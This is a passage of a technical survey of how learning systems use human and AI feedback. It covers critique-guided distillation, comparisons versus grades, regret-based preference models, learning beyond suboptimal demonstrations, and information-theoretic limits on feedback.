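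Their explanation is that a reference solution usually differs from the model's answer even where both are right, so the teacher marks down correct steps for their wording. To prevent this, the critic had to copy each correct step word for word and change only the faulty ones. When it only wrote that a step was correct, training pushed the model away from that step. People rarely write comments in this form, so ordinary human criticism might work less well with this method.

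In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) located the errors in thousands of wrong answers. They then measured, in standard deviations, how much more the teacher's probabilities shifted just after an error than in sound passages of the same answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the extra shift was between −0.17 and 0.14, depending on the task, when the teacher was given a reference solution. It was between 0.75 and 0.99 when the teacher was given a criticism from the much stronger GPT-5.2.

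The critic had an advantage because it had compared the reference solution with the attempt and found the mistake, which the teacher does not do when it only calculates probabilities. Both had seen the same solution, so the critic had no extra information about the right answer. The criticism also made words such as "Wait" and "Actually" more likely after an error, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues saw with solutions.

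### Vague and mistaken criticism

The benefit depends heavily on the critic. In the same study, GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57 to 67 per cent of the wrong answers. When Qwen3-1.7B criticised its own answers, it did so in only 18 to 21 per cent, and the extra shift in probabilities fell to between 0.16 and 0.25.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also examines how reliable a critic is. There, a larger model scores each token of a smaller model's answer. When the larger model continued a wrong answer, it often followed the mistake. On problems it could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82 per cent when it took over at the start of the answer to 29 per cent when it took over near the end. But when it was asked to list the errors, 73 to 81 per cent of those it listed were real, however much the wrong answer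 had misled it.

The paper's method, CriticOPD, therefore has the larger model list the errors and the smaller one rewrite its answer from the last error onwards. This raised the small model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.7 per cent. Replacing the criticism and the reference answer with a generic comment lowered the average by only about 1.5 points, so roughly two thirds of the gain remained. But the critic still determined where the rewriting began, which alone indicates where the model went wrong. Giving the model the correct answer without criticism lowered the average by 5.9 points, probably because it learned to state answers without deriving them.

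One of the paper's baselines, Critique-GRPO, resembles Song and colleagues' approach because the model revises its answers after criticism and learns from the rewards of both versions. It performed worse than the untrained models. Good results from training on revised answers may therefore not carry over to a different model and set of tasks.

None of this measures what happens when a critic is confidently and repeatedly wrong. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, the reward offers some protection, because a wrong answer that results from bad criticism doesn't get a positive advantage. SDPO's loss has no such check, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not learn from misleading feedback.

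Even helpful feedback can lead SDPO's update in the wrong direction. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a teacher can be better on average while the step towards it makes the student worse. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0.45 |
| Teacher with feedback | 55% | 1% | 44% | 0.56 |
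| Student after a small SDPO step | 9% | 69% | 22% | 0.43 |

Here the step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher/student)^0.1 and rescales them. This mainly takes probability from mediocre answers, where the student and teacher differ most, and much of it goes to bad answers. Agrawal and colleagues change the loss so that an idealised step moves the student's probabilities directly towards the teacher's. A step of one tenth would then raise the average to 0.46. Their method also uses disagreements at later tokens to train earlier ones. It scored 48.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, slightly above SDPO.

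### Text alongside a score

Most of these systems still depend on a score. Song and colleagues use the reward to decide which revised answers to reinforce. SDPO leaves the reward out of its loss, but uses test results to find the successful attempts that it shows to the teacher. In an ablation on LiveCodeBench, the model reached 39.9 per cent after 60 training steps with error messages alone, close to GRPO's final 41.2. It reached 42.6 with only its own successful solutions, and 48.3 with both.

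Text can replace a score more easily when the score was already a summary of text. Developers often have a language model grade answers against a list of written criteria and then combine the results into one number. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) proposes showing the criteria to the teacher model instead, so that training keeps the detail.

Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, combined written criticism with a score. They trained a coding agent to solve software problems and to report its work in a particular style, for example by including a table. The agent received an ordinary reward for each criterion. Whenever it failed one, they also inserted a fixed written hint just before the failed turn and used the resulting change in the model's probabilities as an extra training signal for that turn only.

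An agent trained using GRPO with the same kinds of reward never learned three of the seven style criteria, because it never met them by chance and so had no successes to reinforce. With the hints, the agent met those three criteria in 85, 55 and 64 per cent of cases. It solved 33 per cent of the coding problems with either method. Hints without the style rewards worked less well, and the agent solved slightly fewer problems (30 per cent).

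Frans and colleagues also describe a simple way to guard against bad criticism by testing each hint on the untrained model and keeping only those that improve its average performance. This works for a small set of reusable hints, but if a critic writes a new comment on every answer, each comment would need its own test. Cursor, where several of the researchers work, used a version of the method to train its coding model, Composer 2.5.

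## What does each kind of feedback assume about the best outcome?

A teacher who suggests how to correct an answer must believe the change would improve it, and if the teacher is wrong, the agent may learn a mistake. All feedback depends on the teacher's beliefs, but some kinds require a belief about the best possible behaviour, while others require only an opinion about the behaviour the teacher is shown.

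Advice and demonstrations imply that one choice is better than everything else the robot could have done, whereas a comparison implies only that one choice is better than one other. This difference is half of Wirth's case for comparisons.

Grades may or may not assume something about the best outcome. "Fair" could mean "about as good as last week's runs", which assumes nothing about it, but the teacher has to anchor the scale somewhere, and the top often reflects what the teacher thinks is possible. Suppose a teacher has seen the delivery robot arrive late (run B), give up (C) and knock someone over (D), and thinks a late delivery is the best it can do. The teacher gives B the top grade, "good". When the robot then arrives on time in run A, A also gets "good" because there is no higher grade. A teacher comparing the runs would put A ahead of B.

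### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a formula that makes this argument precise. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the teacher is more likely to choose an option the better it is:

P(c) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / (sum of e^(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′)

Here c is the option the teacher chose and r is the reward for a whole run. A sentence or a push has no reward of its own, so ψ maps each option to the run it stands for. β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and at very high β the teacher always chooses the best option. If the options are two runs and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

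The kinds of feedback then differ mainly in their options. The last column shows what an agent could conclude if the teacher never made a mistake.

| Feedback | Options | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs shown | The chosen run is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | Every possible run | The run is at least as good as all others |
| Pushing the robot | Every possible push | The new path is at least as good as any other push would have given |
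| Instruction | Every instruction the teacher might have given | Runs that fit it are at least as good, on average, as runs that fit any other |
| Approval | Approve or disapprove | The run is at least as good as the teacher expected |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or leave it on | Stopping there is at least as good as carrying on |

Suppose the teacher doesn't know the quickest route and demonstrates the late delivery, B. An agent that trusts the teacher completely will wrongly conclude that B is at least as good as A. With a lower β, the agent allows for more mistakes by the teacher. If the four runs are the only options and have their usual utilities of 3, 2, 0 and −20, a teacher with β = 1 would demonstrate A 71 per cent of the time and B 26 per cent. With β = 0.2, the teacher would demonstrate A 42 per cent of the time and B 34 per cent, so a demonstration of B is weak evidence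 against A, but also weak evidence that B is better than giving up. If the same teacher compares B with C instead, the agent learns something true, even if nobody knows about A.

The agent also needs to know which options the teacher had. In a comparison, both runs are on the screen. With a demonstration, the agent has to guess, and it may assume that the teacher could have shown any run at all. If the remote control doesn't allow more than walking pace, the agent may then conclude that the teacher likes slow deliveries. Jeon and colleagues describe relying on unlisted options as powerful but risky.

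An agent can sometimes learn more from an instruction by considering what else the teacher could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a teacher who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot can infer that the teacher wants something else.

The entry for approval differs from the policy-shaping method described earlier, in which Griffith and colleagues treated "right" as evidence that an action was the best one available. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A designer can therefore interpret the same button press as evidence about the best action or as a comparison with what the person expected. Part of what Wirth attributes to the teacher is thus an assumption built into the learning method.

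### Comparing actions, states and whole runs

Comparisons don't always avoid the optimum either, because only comparisons of whole trajectories spare the teacher a forecast.

A teacher who prefers one action to another may be thinking of the immediate result or of everything that follows. Wirth and colleagues explain that judgements about immediate results are hard to use, because the agent can't weigh a gain in one state against a loss in the next. Judgements about long-term results are easy to use, because the agent can take the preferred action in every state, but they depend on how well the agent acts afterwards.

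A teacher could compare actions without knowing the best policy if the behaviour after each action is fixed. In the preference-based policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues, the system simulates taking each action and then following the agent's current policy. The teacher could then compare the simulated runs.

Preferences between states are slightly easier to give, because they don't require comparing actions. However, a long-term preference for one state means that some action there is better than every action available in the other. When Wirth and colleagues rewrite such a preference as a set of comparisons between very short trajectories, their formula includes the optimal policy. A chess player who prefers one position to another also assumes sensible play from then on.

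A comparison of two finished runs doesn't depend on whether the robot could have done better than either, as long as both began in the same situation.

### Judging a clip by what could have happened

Many systems, like that of Christiano and colleagues, show the teacher short segments of behaviour rather than finished runs. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

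Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for every minute until it reaches the door, and the door is five minutes away. In one two-minute clip it drives towards the door, and in another it drives away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward account predicts that people will choose each half the time. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

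where V is the highest return the robot could still get from a state.

| Clip | Total reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the door | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

Under the regret account, the difference in regret is 4, so the logistic curve predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time, and most people surely would choose it.

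But to make this comparison, the judge needs to know V, the return of the best policy. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and they liken this to the usual assumption about demonstrations. A judge with wrong beliefs about the optimum will give wrong answers. For example, if the judge doesn't know that a bridge on the shortest route is closed, the robot's detour will look like a mistake.

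Comparing two finished runs from the same state again doesn't depend on the optimum. V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so only the total rewards matter. Suppose the first robot reaches the door after five minutes, and the second turns round and arrives after nine. Their returns are −5 and −9, which again differ by 4. Wirth's claim therefore holds for finished runs from the same start, but comparing clips requires the forecast that trajectory comparisons were supposed to avoid. Two complete answers to the same prompt also meet these conditions, unless the conversation continues and the annotator has to guess how each answer would affect the rest of it.

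The general version of the model allows for chance by defining regret as the sum over steps of V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Regret therefore measures the quality of the decisions and ignores luck. Suppose someone compares a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket with a clip of a person walking past the shop. They should prefer the first clip under the summed-reward account, but the second under the regret account if the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are trained and asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) builds on this idea, proposing training procedures and interfaces that steer people towards whichever account the learning method assumes.

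Knox and colleagues tested which account describes people better by asking participants recruited online to compare clips of a van driving around a grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants first learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

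The regret model predicted held-out answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, so the regret model's advantage is real but modest, and neither model predicts people well. The team designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. People's answers therefore reflected some idea of what was possible, even though they couldn't have known exactly what the best route was.

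The team also trained agents on the answers. With at least about 180 answers, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. These results included a second batch of answers that the team had collected purely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, that model produced driving worse than random.

A judge's knowledge of the optimum can also help the agent. Suppose the robot earned 1 point for every minute on the road instead of losing 1. It should then never go through the door. This change adds 2 points per minute to every clip, so under the summed-reward account people would give the same answers about clips of equal length. The agent couldn't tell which goal they had. Under the regret account their answers would change, because driving towards the door would now be a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited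 supply of regret-based comparisons is always enough to identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes aren't.

If people judge by regret and the designer assumes summed reward, the reward model will learn the negative regret of each step, called the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and below zero for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. If the model learned these scores accurately, an agent that always took the highest-scoring action would still behave optimally. According to the paper, the summed-reward account is rarely accurate for segments, because people usually care where a segment starts, where it ends and how lucky it was. The paper also notes that the regret account doesn't describe everyone.

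### Learning good behaviour from poor examples

If comparisons don't require an example of the best behaviour, an agent that learns from them should be able to outperform every example it has seen. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) provided early evidence of this on Atari games. For each of eight games, they recorded 12 runs by a partly trained agent and ranked them by score, which gave 66 comparisons.

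They then took many pairs of short clips from the runs, labelled each pair by the ranking of the full runs, and trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model's input was the screen with the score hidden. Finally, they trained a new agent to play, with the predicted reward as its only reward. The table compares this agent with the best of the 12 runs and with an agent trained to imitate the runs.

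| Game | Best run shown | Trained on the ranking | Trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

The agent trained on the ranking beat the best run in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled that run's score in four. Imitation did worse than the average run in every game. Brown and colleagues explain the difference by noting that methods that infer a reward from demonstrations usually seek one that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, which limits the agent to about the demonstrator's level. A reward inferred from a ranking has to account for why some runs are better than others, and it may keep increasing for behavior better than the best run.

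When online workers ranked the runs instead, they put between 63 and 88 per cent of the pairs in the right order, depending on the game. The agent still beat the best run in five of the eight games.

Language models can learn in the same way. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. In their simplest test, they defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings. The starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 sections per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the number to 4.4. Training it with direct preference optimisation to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81.1. When the team reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had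 three sections, it hardly changed.

They then tried to improve Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a general-purpose chatbot that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt, they used a small model's answer as the preferred one and an even smaller model's answer as the rejected one. Nobody judged the answers, because the team assumed that the larger of the two models would usually give the better answer.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Average of the preferred model | Chatbot after training |
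|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The best result matched the 63.0 that the chatbot's developers had reached with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. The first two rows are more convincing evidence for the hypothesis, because the pair behind the best result included Qwen 2.5 3B, which was slightly better than the chatbot on average and twice as good on one mathematics test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chatbot improved from 76.0 to 81.5 by learning from the Llama pair, although the better model in that pair scored only 75.7.

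Training a chatbot on pairs of answers that differ in quality doesn't always improve it. The chatbot got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model to those from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training made the chatbot less likely to give either answer, which does the most harm when both are much better than its own.

They also prove that the effect is possible in a much simpler setting, where two teachers label examples as yes or no and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Training pushes the student towards one teacher and away from the other. Because the first teacher is closer to the truth, the difference between them points partly towards the truth, however weak both are. If α measures how closely a classifier is aligned with the truth, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, the useful part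 of the push is

(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²)

With values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, the two teachers are right about 60 and 53 per cent of the time, the student is right about 80 per cent of the time, and the useful part is 0.072. The student improves if the useful part outweighs the teachers' tendency to reinforce its existing errors, and if training stops in time. When the classifiers have many parameters, their errors rarely line up, so most pairs of teachers will work.

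### Behaviour that nobody has shown

The model that learned to write 81 sections had turned nearly every word into a heading. Its training pairs never contained more than three sections, so they couldn't show that 81 was too many. They favored more sections, and the training method kept pushing the model that way without limit. Nobody was asked to compare an answer with six headings to one with 81, though a person's choice between them would have corrected this at once.

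Atari agents went wrong in a similar way. The best Pong run that Brown and colleagues used was a loss, and their agent learned to play long games in which neither side won by much. In Hero, the learned reward generalized so poorly to unfamiliar play that the agent scored zero. So although the teacher doesn't have to assume anything about the best outcome, an agent that goes beyond the examples does.

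Wirth and colleagues point out that an agent gets feedback only on the pairs it asks about. It can therefore correct its guesses by asking about its new behaviour as it improves, which Christiano and colleagues' system did. But the agent has to produce a better run before the teacher can prefer that run. If the delivery robot never reaches a door, the teacher can only rank its failures and may never find out that the robot could have delivered the parcel.

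A demonstration or a piece of advice can introduce behaviour that the agent would not have found, which partly makes up for the stronger assumption behind it. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot request whichever kind of feedback was expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate.

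## How much information does one piece of feedback carry?

A robot that requests the most informative kind of feedback, as Jeon and colleagues' simulated robot did, needs a measure of information. The usual unit is the bit, which *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) defines as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Doubling the number of alternatives adds one bit, so an answer chosen from N equally likely alternatives carries log₂ N bits.

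| Feedback | Possible answers | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two runs | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison that allows "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 |
| Grade on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 |
| Graded comparison in seven steps | 7 | 2.8 |
| Recommendation of one action out of 17 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Ranking of four runs | 24 | 4.6 |
| Score from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 |
| Demonstration of 20 steps, with three actions to choose from at each | 3.5 billion | 32 |
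| Criticism of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10⁶⁰ | 199 |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists the possible answers in a similar way, but lets a rating be any number in an interval. An interval contains infinitely many numbers, so by this count there is no upper limit on the information a rating can carry. Nobody can rate a run that precisely, and the limits for the other types of feedback are also higher than what a teacher conveys in practice.

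Feedback carries the most information on average when all possible answers are equally likely. The average is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. A pass-or-fail result can carry an average of up to one bit, but if a language model passes one time in a thousand, the average is about 0.01 bits.

### Mistakes and the limits of judgement

Mistakes reduce the information further. If a teacher's comparisons are wrong with probability p, each carries at most

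1 − [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))]

bits. This comes to about 0.53 bits if one answer in ten is wrong, 0.19 if one in four is wrong, and nothing if half are wrong. The loss is steep at first, since a mere 10 per cent of mistakes removes almost half the information.

Five answers to the same question carry less than five times the information of one, because they overlap. If each answer is wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the others, it carries 0.19 bits. Without the overlap, five answers would add up to 0.94 bits, but the majority answer is still wrong about 10 per cent of the time and so carries about 0.52 bits.

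Grades can be wrong more often than comparisons and still be as informative. If a teacher gives the right grade on a five-point scale 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, the grade still carries up to 1.2 bits, more than an error-free comparison.

But adding more grades soon stops helping. Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified tones, tastes and other simple stimuli one at a time. In one, listeners assigned numbers to tones of different pitch. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Adding more tones never raised the information in their answers above about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish six tones. Across all the stimuli, the limit averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, and ranged from 1.6 bits for the curvature of a line to 3.9 for the position of a pointer.

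A finer scale didn't raise the limit. People judging a pointer's position conveyed about 3.25 bits whether they could use any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions that occurred, so a score out of 100 may carry only about half of its nominal 6.6 bits. Miller remarks that psychologists had long used seven-point scales on the intuition that finer ones add little, and that the results for pitch support this intuition.

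Judging several qualities at once conveys more information than judging one, but less than the sum of what each could convey separately. Listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits, although the separate limits add up to 4.8. A teacher who grades a delivery for speed and for safety would probably convey more than with one overall grade, but less than twice as much. The comparison with robot runs is loose, because runs differ from one another in many ways and have no correct grade. The listeners also had the advantage of hearing the correct answer after each attempt.

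### Information about the goal

Much of the information in a demonstration has nothing to do with what the teacher wants. If the teacher steers the delivery robot to the left of a puddle, the choice of left over right adds one bit to the count, but it may have been arbitrary. Similarly, most of the 199 bits in a written criticism reflect the choice of words. Only information that narrows down the teacher's utility or the best policy helps the agent.

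Researchers measure this with expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty about the utility. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that it equals the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose the delivery robot knows that its teacher cares mainly about either speed or battery life, and considers both equally likely:

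| Pair of runs | Chance that the teacher picks the first | Robot's uncertainty | Teacher's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run that drains the battery, slow run that saves it | 90% if speed matters, 10% if battery does | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two almost identical runs | 50% either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On-time delivery, accident | Nearly 100% either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that queries actively estimates the expected information gain for many possible pairs and asks about the pair with the highest. Bıyık and colleagues compared this with an older rule, volume removal, which picks questions to eliminate as many candidate utilities as possible. They prove that under the older rule, showing the person two copies of the same run counts as an ideal question. In simulations of four robot tasks, choosing by information gain sped up learning. In a study with 15 people on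 two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot, participants also found these questions easier. On the simulated tasks, they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives a rule of thumb for choosing comparisons: the two options should differ a lot in their features, but which one people will prefer should not be nearly certain. This rule can mislead an agent when the important difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split between two answers can mean either that they are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that takes effort to notice.

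Xing multiplies the utility difference in the Bradley–Terry model by an attention factor β. Suppose one answer is better by 2 units, but the agent doesn't know which. With β = 1, people choose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and each vote carries about 0.47 bits. With β = 0.1, they choose correctly 55 per cent of the time, and each vote carries about 0.007 bits. When attention is this low, halving it cuts the information to about a quarter. A few careful judgements can therefore carry more information than many hasty ones. Choosing the pairs cleverly doesn't help if people still overlook what makes one answer worse.

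Someone who knows the goal can choose better questions than the agent can. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, note that an agent can expect at most one bit from a comparison it chooses itself, while a teacher can pick a pair whose answer rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits. An agent asking about the same pair would expect that answer only a quarter of the time, and would gain 0.81 bits on average. The teacher can exceed one bit because the choice of pair also carries information. In their simulations, an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds as an agent that chose its own questions. The teacher must know what the agent has already learned, and part of the advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons.

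With language models, the evidence for active querying is mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection with equal budgets during direct preference optimisation, and found random selection hard to beat. Information about utility may also be the wrong target for this kind of training. The two new selection methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality because they are good for fine-tuning, even though the answer is fairly predictable.

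### From grades to comparisons and back

Counting can also illustrate Wirth and colleagues' argument that grades can be converted into comparisons, but not the reverse. The robot's four grades determined the ranking except for the order of A and B, so one more answer, carrying at most one bit, completes it.

Now suppose the teacher ranks four runs in the order A, B, C, D without grading them. There are 15 ways to assign the grades "good", "fair" and "bad" consistent with this order, including grading all four "good" or all four "bad". Learning which one the teacher would choose could take up to 3.9 more bits, and further comparisons among the four runs would provide none of them.

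Two equal grades show only that both runs fell between the same boundaries, which may be far apart. A and B got the same grade although their utilities are 3 and 2, so the agent should leave the pair out rather than record them as equally good. An answer of "about equal" in a direct comparison is evidence about the size of the gap, because in Bıyık and colleagues' model a person is likely to give it only when the difference in utility is small. With their setting for how large a difference people notice, the teacher would call A and B about equal 38 per cent of the time, and A and C, whose utilities differ by 3, only 10 per cent of the time.

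### When comparing beats scoring

An agent can work out comparisons from grades or scores, which suggests that a teacher should always grade or score. Information theory seems to support this, since no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this holds for people.

They set seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate quantities, such as the distance between two cities, or to say which of two quantities was larger. They then turned the estimates into comparisons and counted the mistakes. The times are medians for the whole task.

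| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when computed from scores | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
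| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The images and taglines had no correct answers, so the table shows how often people disagreed about them. Direct comparisons were more accurate in every task. For city distances, a direct comparison carried up to 0.34 bits, while a comparison computed from scores carried about 0.005. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring both in their heads and checking which number is higher. If they did, the two methods would produce similar mistakes.

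The experiment's design favours comparisons over numeric scores in two ways. People had to estimate distances and the frequencies of notes as numbers, which is harder than calling a delivery "fair". Comparing items in pairs can also require fewer answers than scoring each one, which may explain part of the time saved.

Scores still contain information about size that a comparison lacks, so Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparing gives better estimates of the underlying values. Suppose n answers are spread evenly over d items. Let σ_c be the typical error in a score and σ_o the typical error in judging the difference between two items. The smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is

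scoring: dσ_c² / n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n

Here κ is the chance of getting the easiest possible comparison right times the chance of getting it wrong. It is at most 0.25, and it is small when some items are so far apart that people almost never confuse them. Such comparisons are reliable but reveal little about how far apart the items are.

Both formulas contain d/n, so the choice between the methods depends only on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how widely the items vary, not on how many items or answers there are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. Comparing is better when its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scoring.

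The theory doesn't settle how low that is, because the two bounds for comparing are so far apart. Even with κ at 0.25, comparing is certain to be better only if σ_c is at least about nine times σ_o, and scoring is certain to be better only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. If people confuse the two most distant items 2 per cent of the time, the factor of nine grows to about 100. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each method's noise in a trial with a few items whose true values are known.

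For three of the tasks, they also fitted both models to answers from groups of five people. The comparisons gave clearly better estimates of city distances, with a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33, and somewhat better estimates of pitch, at 0.44 against 0.51. For spelling mistakes the two were almost equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. The comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. Before measuring the errors, however, the team rescaled both sets of estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, which gave the comparisons a scale that they can't provide on their own.

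### What unlimited feedback would leave open

Counting bits shows how quickly an agent can learn, but some facts about the reward may stay hidden no matter how many answers the teacher gives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. An agent can't detect those changes from that kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

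| Data | Changes that the agent can't detect |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of every complete run | Moving reward from one step of a run to another |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | The same, and adding a fixed amount to every run |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | None |
| Comparisons of clips, without mistakes | Multiplying every reward by the same positive number and, in some tasks, other changes that preserve the order |
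| Demonstrations by a teacher who makes worse mistakes less often | Moving reward between steps, or between the possible results of an action if the average stays the same |
| Demonstrations by a perfect teacher | Any change that keeps the same actions best wherever the teacher goes |

None of these sources reveals the reward for steps that can never happen.

Suppose the teacher values a delivery at 2 points. The agent might learn a reward that gives 1 point for crossing the bridge halfway and 1 for reaching the door, and removes the first point if the robot turns back. Without discounting, complete runs have the same totals under both rewards, so the agent can't distinguish them even from exact scores. This does no harm, because both rewards lead to the same best policy.

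Comparisons reveal more when the teacher sometimes makes mistakes. A teacher who never errs would give the same answers whether the accident had a utility of −20 or −1, but if the teacher errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data. Without such mistakes, an ordering may not be enough to choose between policies like the hasty and the cautious one.

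*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that a complete set of comparisons, which can include runs with different starting points, leaves fewer possible rewards than a complete set of perfect demonstrations or of corrections. A single demonstration can still rule out more rewards than a single comparison, which fits Jeon and colleagues' preference for demonstrations early on.

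The gaps matter more when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a street is clear half the time and blocked the other half, and demonstrations show that taking it is worth 1 point on average. They can't show whether the reward is 1 point in either case, or 4 when the street is clear and −2 when it is blocked. In a town where such streets are blocked 90 per cent of the time, taking one would be worth 1 point under the first reward and −1.4 under the second.

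Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a dataset of a given size contains, which a designer with a limited budget needs to know.

### Information per minute

The teacher's time is usually the limit, and richer feedback tends to take longer to give. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between how much feedback conveys and how efficiently people can give it. Scores express more than comparisons but take more mental effort, and corrections take both effort and skill. Language conveys a great deal but is hard to turn into a reward model.

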